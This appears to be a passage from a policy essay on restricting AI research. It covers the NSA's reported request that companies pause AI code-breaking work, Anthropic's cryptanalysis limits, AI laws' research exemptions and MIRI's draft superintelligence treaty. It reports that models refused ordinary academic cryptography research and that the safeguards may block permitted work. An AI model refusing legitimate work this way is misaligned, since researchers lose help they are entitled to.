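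The NSA was already closely involved with these companies. In August its deputy director said that the agency wanted access to all AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA also had a leading role in the government's new voluntary programme for testing models.

On 6 December, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The Jerusalem Post ran the report as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. One of the two people said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's work came almost to a standstill in November. The report gives no month for OpenAI, but the news site The Information had written on 30 November that the company had recently paused.

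The *New York Times* had reported the request on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises the newspaper's account, which also relies on unnamed people. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their work on the subject and leave any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Reuters' sources said that all three companies had paused, but VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had.

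Anthropic and OpenAI do not mention a pause in their joint statement. They defend the research, saying that they test their models' abilities before release and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The statement is compatible with the reports, since a company can comply with a request it thinks is a mistake.

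On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people", according to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause or narrow their cryptography research. An agency could ask for a pause in one small field and still believe it was not slowing technology down. The NSA probably did make the request, since several news organisations reported it and neither the companies nor the NSA have specifically denied it. The dates are less certain, particularly Anthropic's, which rests on one person's account.

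### The rules under consideration

Reuters' sources also described three possible rules, which the NSA has shared with the companies. Each deals with a different danger:

| Possible rule | Danger it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People in the AI industry need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work | Spies or disloyal employees inside a company | Discoveries by researchers abroad |
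| The NSA gets a first look at significant code-breaking findings | A company publishes or leaks a finding before the government has prepared | When the NSA would have to warn everyone else |
| Companies limit how far commercial users can search for weaknesses | A customer finds a weakness with a company's model | The same search with an open-weight model |

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The Commerce Department, which has usually controlled the spread of American cryptography, had not commented. A clearance requirement would be the strictest US restriction on cryptographic technology since the export controls of the 1990s. Private employees often need clearances for sensitive government work, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical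 science. Unlike a contractor, a company that funds its own mathematical research may have no government contract under which it agreed to such a requirement.

The clearance rule, as Reuters describes it, applies to people in the AI industry, so it would not cover a professor who works without a company. The summary of Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) goes further, saying that the NSA has "directed" the companies to limit their research and that academics would lose access to AI tools for encryption research unless the agency approved them. It also says the NSA's legal authority is unclear.

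The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a limit on commercial users would also affect any professor or student who depends on a commercial model, even if no rule mentioned universities. If the government extended the clearance rule to universities, many doctoral students would be shut out, because US clearances normally go only to citizens.

An informal arrangement could be harder to challenge than a formal one. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If he is right, a company that wants to release its next model has a strong reason to agree when the agency asks for something else. Daniel Bernstein could sue in the 1990s because officials had told him he needed a licence for his encryption program, but a student whose chatbot declines to help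 has no government decision to take to court.

### Anthropic's limits on its customers

On 8 December Anthropic introduced its own limits in *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*. The update bans customers from using its Claude models to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems on which that cryptography relies. New safeguards on the company's strongest models block such work, including attacks on the post-quantum standards.

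Customers can still add encryption to an app, look for bugs in cryptography code and replace outdated methods. But Anthropic admits the safeguards may block some permitted work, such as designing new cryptography, and research in number theory or computational complexity, the study of how much computation problems require. Ronald Rivest had a similar worry in 1980, when the NSA took an interest in Leonard Adleman's grant.

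The limits apply to every customer, including those Anthropic has verified for security work. Anthropic loosens its other hacking restrictions for people with the right credentials, but here a leading cryptographer gets the same refusal as an anonymous user. Students are therefore not disadvantaged by having no track record, but a university also cannot get the limits lifted by vouching for them.

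Anthropic expects the change to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on Claude Opus, one of the models concerned, or fewer than 6 in 100,000. This figure is a poor measure of how much the change would hinder research, because very few customers are cryptographers. If 5 sessions in 100,000 were academic work on cryptography, Anthropic could block all of them and still be below its estimate. The share of legitimate cryptography sessions that the safeguards stop would be a more useful figure.

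Before Anthropic's announcement, colleagues had already told Grubbs that leading models were refusing to help with ordinary academic research, including some they would have helped with only weeks earlier. He does not say how many people this happened to or which models they used. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that broad restrictions would be a catastrophe for public research on cryptography.

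He expects the first effects on universities to look trivial, since professors can go back to pen and paper. He thinks some American cryptographers would later move to Europe and others would join AI companies, where their research would be effectively secret. Talented foreign students would study elsewhere. Large firms such as Google and Oracle could probably negotiate exceptions that start-ups and independent researchers could not get.

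These are predictions, made when the limits were new. The most persuasive is about who would get exceptions, because company employees can already use unreleased models that outsiders can't. His most urgent worry is about defenders. Engineers who must replace weak encryption need to understand the attacks, find the vulnerable systems and compare possible replacements. Anthropic's rules allow much of the routine work, but an engineer who asks whether a replacement would survive a new kind of attack is asking almost the same question as an attacker.

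### Who should decide

In a podcast released on 6 December, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said officials were right to decide that the government should control how AI code-breaking research is done, who sees the results, and when. He called the research a "huge national security issue" and a special case, because the government has such a strong interest in encryption. Two days later, Grubbs reports, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that perhaps only the government and national laboratories should have some dangerous AI abilities, such as code-breaking.

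There is a good case for giving the government a say. A company cannot easily judge which foreign services are close to the same discovery, or which military systems use the affected method. VandeHei adds that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models and handle an encryption crisis. It would also be odd for two or three private companies alone to decide when the rest of the world learns that its encryption is weak.

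The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it can benefit from a weakness as long as nobody fixes it. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives two reasons for caution. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the government's own Clipper chip. In 2013, leaked documents showed that the NSA had secretly sought to weaken cryptographic protections, partly by influencing a NIST standard for generating the random numbers that keys depend on. NIST later withdrew the algorithm, Dual_EC_DRBG, and the affair damaged trust in the government's role in setting standards.

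Castro argues from this history that outside researchers must stay free to look for flaws, and that limiting them would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports the same concern among major companies and independent experts, who said controls on research would harm national security. The Clipper case supports Castro well, because an outsider found a flaw in a system the government was promoting. The Dual_EC_DRBG case is mainly an argument against letting the NSA decide alone what happens to a weakness.

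The agency's conduct in 2026 gives some reason to trust it, because it warned the public, and VandeHei reports that it did so sooner than even the companies expected. But he dates the private talks to the summer, and the warning came in December. The companies will not say exactly when they made their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government waited. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Democracy Now! that experts had known for some time that the world needed newer encryption, but that the change should not have been so rushed. He wanted much clearer information from the government.

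Giving the NSA a first look at findings would be easier to defend with a deadline. The agency could have a fixed number of weeks to study a finding, after which a body with no code-breaking role, such as NIST, would decide what to tell the public. The reported proposals include no such limit. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s let authors publish even if the agency objected, but it is unknown whether companies would have the same right.

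### Whether a pause helps if others continue

The most prominent critic of slowing down is Goldwasser, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. In Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she distinguishes caution about disclosing a discovery from slowing discovery. She welcomes coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers, and she accepts that defenders may need time before the details are published. But people trust modern cryptography because researchers have spent decades publicly trying to break it, and she doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. A blunter version of the objection,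 "No way to maintain a monopoly over math", appears in the headline of Constantin (2026), *NSA AI cryptography curbs*.

Mathematics is hard to contain, but a pause could still delay a rival that would otherwise steal the result. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. The value of a pause therefore depends on whether a rival would get a method sooner by stealing it or by finding it independently.

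Suppose that without a pause, the American companies would soon find a new method and a rival would steal it in 6 months. If the rival would need 18 months to find the method alone, a pause that kept the companies from finding it would delay the rival by 12 months. If the rival could find it alone in 6 months, the pause would not delay the rival.

Nobody has published an estimate of either number, but the joint statement gives some evidence about the second. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so others with comparable models probably can too. The companies do not say whether they found the same weaknesses, and both have some of the strongest models in the world, so a weaker rival would probably take longer. Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from a few months to nearly two years. Once open models reach the same level, a rival would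 not need a strong model of its own.

The public warnings may also have made independent discovery easier. Bostrom would call this an idea hazard, since researchers everywhere now know there is something to find and can infer where to look from the comments about RSA and elliptic curves. The warnings were probably still worth it. Few organisations would have hurried an expensive change without being told why, and Reuters reports that Google and the software community Mozilla responded by moving faster to more advanced encryption. The announcement also set off a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography.

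A pause does little to protect the findings that the companies already have. These are stored on computers, and enough people know about them that Cloudflare and British officials have commented. Better security would protect against theft more directly, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Clearances might also help by making it harder for a spy to join the team, but they would help much less at a university whose researchers have no access to the secret findings.

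### What a short pause could achieve

Even a 12-month delay would help only some defenders. In the example above, a rival that started in December 2026 would get the method in June 2027 without a pause and in June 2028 with one. An organisation that finished switching in early 2028 would benefit, because it would finish before the rival had the method. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish by mid-2027, so they would gain little. A company that needed until 2032 would still be exposed for four years, though it would have a little longer to protect its most important systems.

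A long pause has a serious drawback, because the same research tests the encryption that everyone is supposed to adopt. On 30 November Anthropic published AI-assisted findings on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several post-quantum standards rely on lattice problems that are very hard to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI say these findings are unrelated to the weaknesses they reported to the government. Goldwasser considers them important but not alarming. The new attack works only on certain structured lattices, and it would need a quantum computer and other resources on an astronomical scale to threaten systems in use today. It does not improve on known attacks that ordinary computers could run against mainstream lattice cryptography.

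Castro thinks the same papers raise questions about how much safety margin some lattice methods have. The disagreement is a reason to keep testing. Many organisations can still change their plans if researchers find a serious flaw in a post-quantum standard in 2027, but they may have to replace their encryption a second time if the flaw is found in 2032. The reports do not say whether the pause covers this testing. Anthropic's publication suggests that the pause did not stop every release of cryptography results, but the company's rules for customers explicitly cover attacks on post-quantum standards.

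A pause of a few months is easier to justify. The companies could use it to secure what they have found, and the government could work out which critical systems rely on the affected methods. They could also agree on who should hear about the next discovery, and in what order. None of this requires stopping research on the post-quantum standards or research by academics who have never seen the secret findings. A useful pause would have a published end date, so the NSA would have to give a reason for extending it. By early December, Anthropic's reported pause had lasted about two months, and nobody had named a date or a condition for ending it.

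Once research resumed, the companies could follow Goldwasser's advice and keep looking for weaknesses while delaying publication of the details. The delay would have to be much longer than for a software flaw. Some details might need to stay secret for years, while more and more engineers learned parts of them to replace the affected systems.

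## Proposed bans on lines of AI research, and laws that exempt research

The NSA apparently asked AI companies to pause their code-breaking research, though no law required them to. Current AI laws would not have helped the agency much, because they mostly exempt research. Some researchers, however, want an international ban on whole lines of AI research. They think limits on computing power will stop working as people learn to build the same systems with less computing power.

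### The research exemptions in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, exempts research in two ways. Article 2(6), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. The reason, according to Recital 25 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that the law should respect freedom of science.

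The Act's general provisions, which include both exemptions, have applied since February 2025. Most of the other rules followed on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules for high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The "sole purpose" test is strict. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, reads the exemption as narrow and points out that it does not cover every model a company keeps in-house. A commercial chatbot also does not become exempt just because a scientist uses it.

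Suppose a student trains a model to predict exam results for her thesis and tests it on old records. The Act does not apply. She could lose the exemption in several ways:

- The university's admissions office starts using the model to rank applicants. It now serves another purpose, and a high-risk one, so the stricter rules would apply from December 2027.
- She sells the model, or a company builds it into a product.
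- She tries it out on real applicants. Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so she would have to show that the model still serves only research.

Giving the model away is harder to classify. Under the Act, a model is on the market if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. A student who posts the weights with her thesis probably isn't acting commercially, but a start-up that gives away a model to attract customers probably is. People affected by the law have asked the European Commission to clarify the research exemptions, according to Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations.

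The exemptions depend on a model's purpose, regardless of how dangerous it is. The reversed drug-design program that proposed nerve agents would have had a good case for an exemption, because Ekins and Urbina ran it only as an experiment.

### Size thresholds in California and New York

California and New York have protected small developers by regulating only very large models. California's governor approved SB 53 in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

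No student will reach 10^26 operations by accident, because one Nvidia H100 chip running at its full speed of about 10^15 operations a second would need roughly 3,200 years to do so.

New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that California has no such broad exemption. California's universities hardly need one while the threshold is so high.

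| Law | What it leaves out | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models built and used only for scientific research, and development work before a model goes on the market or into service | Yes, apart from the high-risk rules |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, plus academic research at the state's colleges and universities | No, from 1 January 2027 |

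New York's law most likely does not apply to a student who fine-tunes someone else's very large open model. The law counts the original training run towards the total, but the New York State Senate's text defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the student used very little.

Under these laws, even the largest companies may research what they like, but they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements. New York's definition of catastrophic risk includes a simple test of marginal risk, since it excludes information that people can find in a similar form without an AI model.

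Congress may replace the state rules. A House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A later Senate draft would also override them and would let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That power would be much stronger than anything in SB 53, but it applies to finished models, and people who want to ban research think it is too late to intervene at that stage.

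### The argument from cheaper algorithms

An early form of their argument dates from December 2015, when OpenAI launched with a promise to share its research. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?* that if everyone has the best designs, the most careless person in the world determines how fast AI advances. A careful group that stops to make its system safe gets overtaken. He accepted that openness keeps one group from monopolising AI, and thought this would matter most if progress was slow and AI was easy to control.

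In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom expected openness to do more good than harm in the short and medium term, because useful technology would spread faster. He worried about the final stage of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A laboratory with a two-year lead could spend a year on safety and still finish first, but not if openness had cut its lead to three months. He therefore favoured partial openness, in which a laboratory shares its safety techniques and lets outsiders examine its plans and goals.

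Alexander and Bostrom were mostly concerned with who develops the technology first. The newer argument is that a limit on computing power becomes less effective if research continues. That is the reason for the research ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover models of that scale. The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site.

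In their proposed agreement, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations, which is slow enough to discourage most people. After four years of progress at that rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 18 days. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

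They also worry that the computing needed for AI could drop suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at once. An approach to AI unlike today's might need far less computing from the start.

The arithmetic is right, but the threefold rate comes from a period when companies could run ever larger experiments. A cap on computing would probably slow that research too, so the limit should erode more slowly than calculated. The steep fall in the cost of training GPT-2 suggests that it would still erode.

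Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that it should be illegal to go on publishing research into more efficient and more powerful AI techniques. Their argument applies whatever the researcher's intentions, because a method that makes training cheaper does so for everyone who reads the paper, and nobody can withdraw it later. The book's website has *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which they offer as an illustration and expect experts to rewrite.

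This argument for a research ban depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building it with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement. The argument gives little reason to accept a ban to readers who think the danger is remote or that better defences could deal with it.

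### What the draft agreement would restrict

Article VIII of the draft covers only research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training a model across many separate sites, or for staying below the limits on computing
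- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The draft would keep work on particular applications legal, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots built for specific tasks, as long as it does not advance general abilities. People could keep using existing AI models, and training runs below 10^22 operations would need no approval.

An international technical body would sort the restricted work into research that states must monitor and research they must prevent. The division responsible for this sorting would include a representative from each member state, and it could change the definitions as conditions change or when a researcher asks. The body would answer to an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. States would have to avoid "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing"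 or otherwise helping with prohibited research, so they could not evade the rules by moving work abroad.

Monitoring would work as follows:

1. Each country sets up an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and tells them where the boundary is.
2. The agency punishes prohibited research. It also runs a secure channel for people who discover something restricted by accident.
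3. American and Chinese officials interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work close to them. The researcher's own government may watch the interview.
4. Officials keep track of where these people work, and place auditors inside some high-risk organisations.
5. For training runs that need approval, inspectors check that developers use only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone has done secret research.

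The draft was republished in July 2026 in the proceedings of an AI safety conference and still includes the admission that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Drawing and enforcing the boundary

The exemption for applications depends on people being able to tell a specific use from a general advance. But in 2017 Google researchers presented the transformer largely as a better way to translate between languages, and it only later became the basis of nearly every strong AI model. A rule that encouraged work on translation might well have let it through.

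Scher and colleagues expect hard cases, so they want a permanent office to answer researchers' questions, which they compare to the US agency that makes everyday decisions about what counts as a nuclear secret. The office would help someone who suspects a problem, but not someone who has no idea their translation method will matter. Article VIII of the draft covers "significant" gains in capability, but in their notes they say the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI cheaper to train or more capable. That broader ban would apply to a doctoral student who found a way to save 5% of a training run, even though the wording of Article VIII would not.

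Universities would have to enforce this boundary. Because the draft covers teaching and supervision as well as publishing, a professor would need to decide whether a student's question was allowed before anyone knew the answer. The NSA's voluntary review in the 1980s dealt with a few dozen cryptographers, whereas Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the restricted research. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and attendance at the main AI conferences at about 70,000.

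They reply that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a country could start by restricting funding and publication. This would probably work quite well in universities, since academics gain little from results they can't publish. It would work less well on an anonymous hobbyist, and the draft concedes that a small group working on an unfamiliar approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. Scher also acknowledged in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, how hard it is to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity.

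A ban could delay progress without stopping every student. If it cut algorithmic progress from threefold a year to 1.5-fold, reducing training time from four years to 18 days would take nearly 11 years instead of four. The 1.5-fold rate is only an assumption.

AI models that do research themselves are a bigger threat to the plan. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so officials could let people run them freely. They warned that monitoring would get harder as models improved. Company models have since found weaknesses in widely used encryption, so it is less safe to assume that existing models can't find better training methods. Officials also can't learn much by interviewing a model's user about research that the user barely understands.

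### Safety research, free speech and government power

Some of the research the agreement would stop also makes AI safer. In one common technique, people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it to get AI to do what people want, and it also made chatbots far more useful. Article VIII does not mention safety research, so the technical body would have to decide whether a method like this counts as a prohibited improvement.

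The authors reply that the pause is meant to give safety researchers time, possibly decades. They reject the idea that AI could soon take over the safety work and make a short pause sufficient, because early systems might not be good enough and stronger ones might not be trustworthy. That doubt is reasonable, but the authors also suggest lifting the restrictions once the field has a years-long record of solving such problems. Researchers would have to build that record on models much weaker than the ones the authors worry about, and evidence from weak models may not settle whether a superintelligence would be safe.

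In the United States, a ban on publishing would also raise First Amendment problems. Courts have given source code some protection as speech, and a scientific paper has a stronger claim. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act, which makes even private work on nuclear weapons secret by default. They admit that nobody knows whether this is constitutional, since the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could decide. The comparison is also limited because the government argued in that case that a single article about the hydrogen bomb was dangerous, while the danger from training methods comes from hundreds of papers over many years. It would be hard to convince a judge that any particular one had to be stopped.

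Their other American precedents are patent secrecy orders and the arms-export rules for encryption. These show that the government has restricted research before, and that doing so can go badly, as George Davida found. Refusing to fund a line of work is legally much easier than restricting it, but would not affect companies that pay for their own research.

Governments could also abuse the system. A state that knows where every AI researcher works, and can question them about their ideas, could use this to punish critics or help its own companies. The authors accept the risk but think the alternative is worse, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence first, perhaps as few as one to ten people, might hold unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers, international control and transparency as safeguards.

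That reply is convincing only to someone who already expects superintelligence fairly soon. The powers over researchers would exist from the first day, whether or not the danger turned out to be real. The agreement's articles on research let people request changes to the definitions but provide no independent body to hear appeals. The lack of such a body was also the main fault of the secrecy orders. Adding one would weaken the agreement very little.

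### The lawsuit against five AI developers

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could one day destroy humanity.

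The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, an ordinary consumer and business statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the complaint calls unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Both are as much lines of research as products. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

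A judge would have the same trouble defining the research to be banned as the treaty's technical body, with less expertise and no inspectors. The companies' warnings are evidence that the risk is serious, but they are too general to show which experiment a court should forbid now. SB 53 also makes the case harder, since California's legislature considered the same risks and chose disclosure over a ban.

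If the plaintiffs won, the order would bind only the companies they sued, so foreign laboratories could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. University researchers are not defendants either, so they could still publish a cheaper way to train a model.

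## The criteria compared across the cases

Anyone who restricts research, whether a judge, a treaty body or a student with a copied model, needs a way to tell which work is dangerous. Researchers proposed criteria for AI in three papers published within about a year of the GPT-2 announcement.

### Criteria for "forbidden knowledge"

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, uses this phrase for knowledge that people consider too dangerous, sensitive or taboo to produce or share. He suggests rating a result on five scales:

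- how much harm it could do, from hurting a few individuals to disrupting a whole society
- how soon somebody could misuse it
- how hard it is to obtain the knowledge, data and hardware
- how much skill it takes
- how easily others would notice the misuse

These ratings do not add up to a score, because a high rating is worrying for harm but reassuring for skill, where it means few people could misuse the result. Hagendorff's "ease of access" scale also runs opposite to its name, with knowledge that anyone can buy rated "low" and classified knowledge rated "high". He gives no weights or threshold, so a review panel could use the scales to organise a discussion but not to reach a decision.

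His ladder of availability is more practical. It rises from a bare idea through a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program that a computer can't run), a detailed paper, training data, a trained model and source code to a finished product. Each step up reduces the skill needed to use the result. The makers of Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, stopped at pseudocode because they did not want to harm online poker.

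Hagendorff also answers the common excuse that if one group doesn't do the research, someone else will. He argues that restraint spreads by example, and that someone else only might do the research, because major discoveries are not inevitable. His evidence for the first argument comes from other areas, such as households buying solar panels, and the GPT-2 case offers evidence both for and against it. Connor Leahy followed OpenAI's example, but Gokaslan and Cohen built their copy because OpenAI had withheld the original. The second argument is stronger, because people can try to estimate how likely others are to do the research.

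### Why people disagree about openness

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) starts from a conflict within the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI. One principle is to restrict access when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety, and another is to keep AI research open to everyone.

Some people value openness so highly that they would reject almost any restriction. Hagendorff reports how mathematicians typically reply when someone asks if they would publish a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA encryption. They would post it online immediately, because they consider that their right. But Whittlestone and Ovadya think most disagreements come down to three kinds of belief:

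- Beliefs about risks: how much harm misuse could do, and how much harm could follow if a few laboratories controlled the technology.
- Beliefs about efficacy: whether withholding a result would prevent misuse, or another group would soon release the same thing.
- Beliefs about future needs: whether far more dangerous systems are coming soon, so that the field should practise restraint now.

These categories explain why the two sides in the GPT-2 dispute were often arguing about different questions. Gokaslan and Cohen argued about efficacy. Leahy changed his mind because of future needs, so proof that GPT-2 was harmless would not have made him change it again. In the code-breaking dispute, Grubbs worries about a different risk, that restrictions would give power to the NSA, which he says has tried to control independent cryptography for half a century.

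Whittlestone and Ovadya also want an established process for these decisions, so that a laboratory can't use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep its advances to itself. Researchers already withhold code and data for commercial reasons, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the motive is commercial or a concern about misuse.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe considered only security, not other benefits of publishing such as economic growth. In their model, how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers, and on whether they can use it. Their ability to use it depends on whether they read and understand research, how much of what they need is in the paper, and whether they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack, as when a published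 detector helps people learn to evade it.

Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what the researchers release. A new insight mostly helps strong teams that had come close to finding it. Code helps people who could not have written it, and trained weights help people who could not have paid for the training.

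The same two factors apply to defenders. If a danger is already obvious, for example, raising the alarm adds little. Three more factors matter for defenders:

- how many extra people will work on a solution once they know about the problem
- whether a good solution exists
- how easily it can reach everyone who needs it

Software flaws do well on nearly all of these criteria, because a fix usually comes quickly and removes the flaw completely. They are also so common that attackers may well find them even if nobody publishes them. Gokaslan used software flaws as a comparison when he told Shevlane and Dafoe that OpenAI's delay of several months was too long, since security researchers often wait only about a month before they publish.

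A month's delay is long enough if the maker can write a fix in that time. The comparison no longer holds when nobody knows what a fix would look like, because waiting may then only postpone the harm. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. They exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which society cannot easily give up. Software that detects fake voices would have to listen to ordinary calls, and would sometimes flag real voices as fake. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. When the developers of Grover, a fake-news model, filtered Grover's articles through its own detector, the articles that got through were harder to catch.

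In other fields there may be no defence to prepare. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV, and a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

Shevlane and Dafoe concluded tentatively that publishing AI research with a risk of misuse would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They argued from examples and did not measure the fraction. Some AI research now falls within the software case, because models such as Claude Mythos Preview find ordinary, fixable bugs. The weaknesses that AI companies found in encryption in 2026 are much closer to the voice example than to software flaws, because replacing the mathematics takes years.

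They also advise researchers to ignore the argument that another group will publish the same result anyway, and to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is good advice for a conference or a regulator, whose decisions apply to many people. But in a field with no common rule, a researcher who follows it may prevent nothing, because another group can still publish the result.

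### Eight criteria

Taken together, the three papers and the cases suggest eight things to consider:

1. Severity: how much harm the worst plausible misuse would do.
2. Directness: how much more work it would take to turn the result into harm.
3. Marginal risk: how much the result adds to what people can already do.
4. Defence: whether anyone can prepare for the misuse, and how long that would take.
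5. Reversibility: which step nobody can take back.
6. Time: how soon others will reach the same result.
7. Cost: what other researchers lose, especially newcomers.
8. Fairness: whether the people affected get reasons, a time limit and an appeal.

Severity includes more than the harm from deliberate attacks. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, the US government's biosecurity advisers also wanted assessors to consider laboratory accidents, economic damage and the growing danger as more laboratories take up the same work.

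*What next for gain-of-function research in Europe?* explains that European biologists must also show that only a gain-of-function experiment could give them the information they need. This requirement is relevant to how much a restriction would hold back science. If a safer experiment would answer the same question, forbidding the dangerous one holds science back very little.

For the eight cases, the criteria that concern the danger look like this:

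| Case | Severity | Directness | Marginal risk | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic cryptography, 1970s | High for the NSA, which could lose foreign intelligence | High: a programmer could build the code from the paper | High: little like it was public | The papers themselves helped defenders |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Moderate | High: anyone with the weights could run it | Low, in hindsight | Partial: detectors were unreliable |
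| Conference review of AI papers | Mostly low | Usually low | Often unknown | Possible if authors warn those affected |
| Toxic-molecule experiment, 2022 | High | Low: it takes chemists and a laboratory | Low: known nerve agents are public | Limited |
| Evo 2, 2025 | Very high | Low: it takes a laboratory | Unknown | Slow: vaccines take time |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | High | High | High until open models catch up | Good: makers can fix most software |
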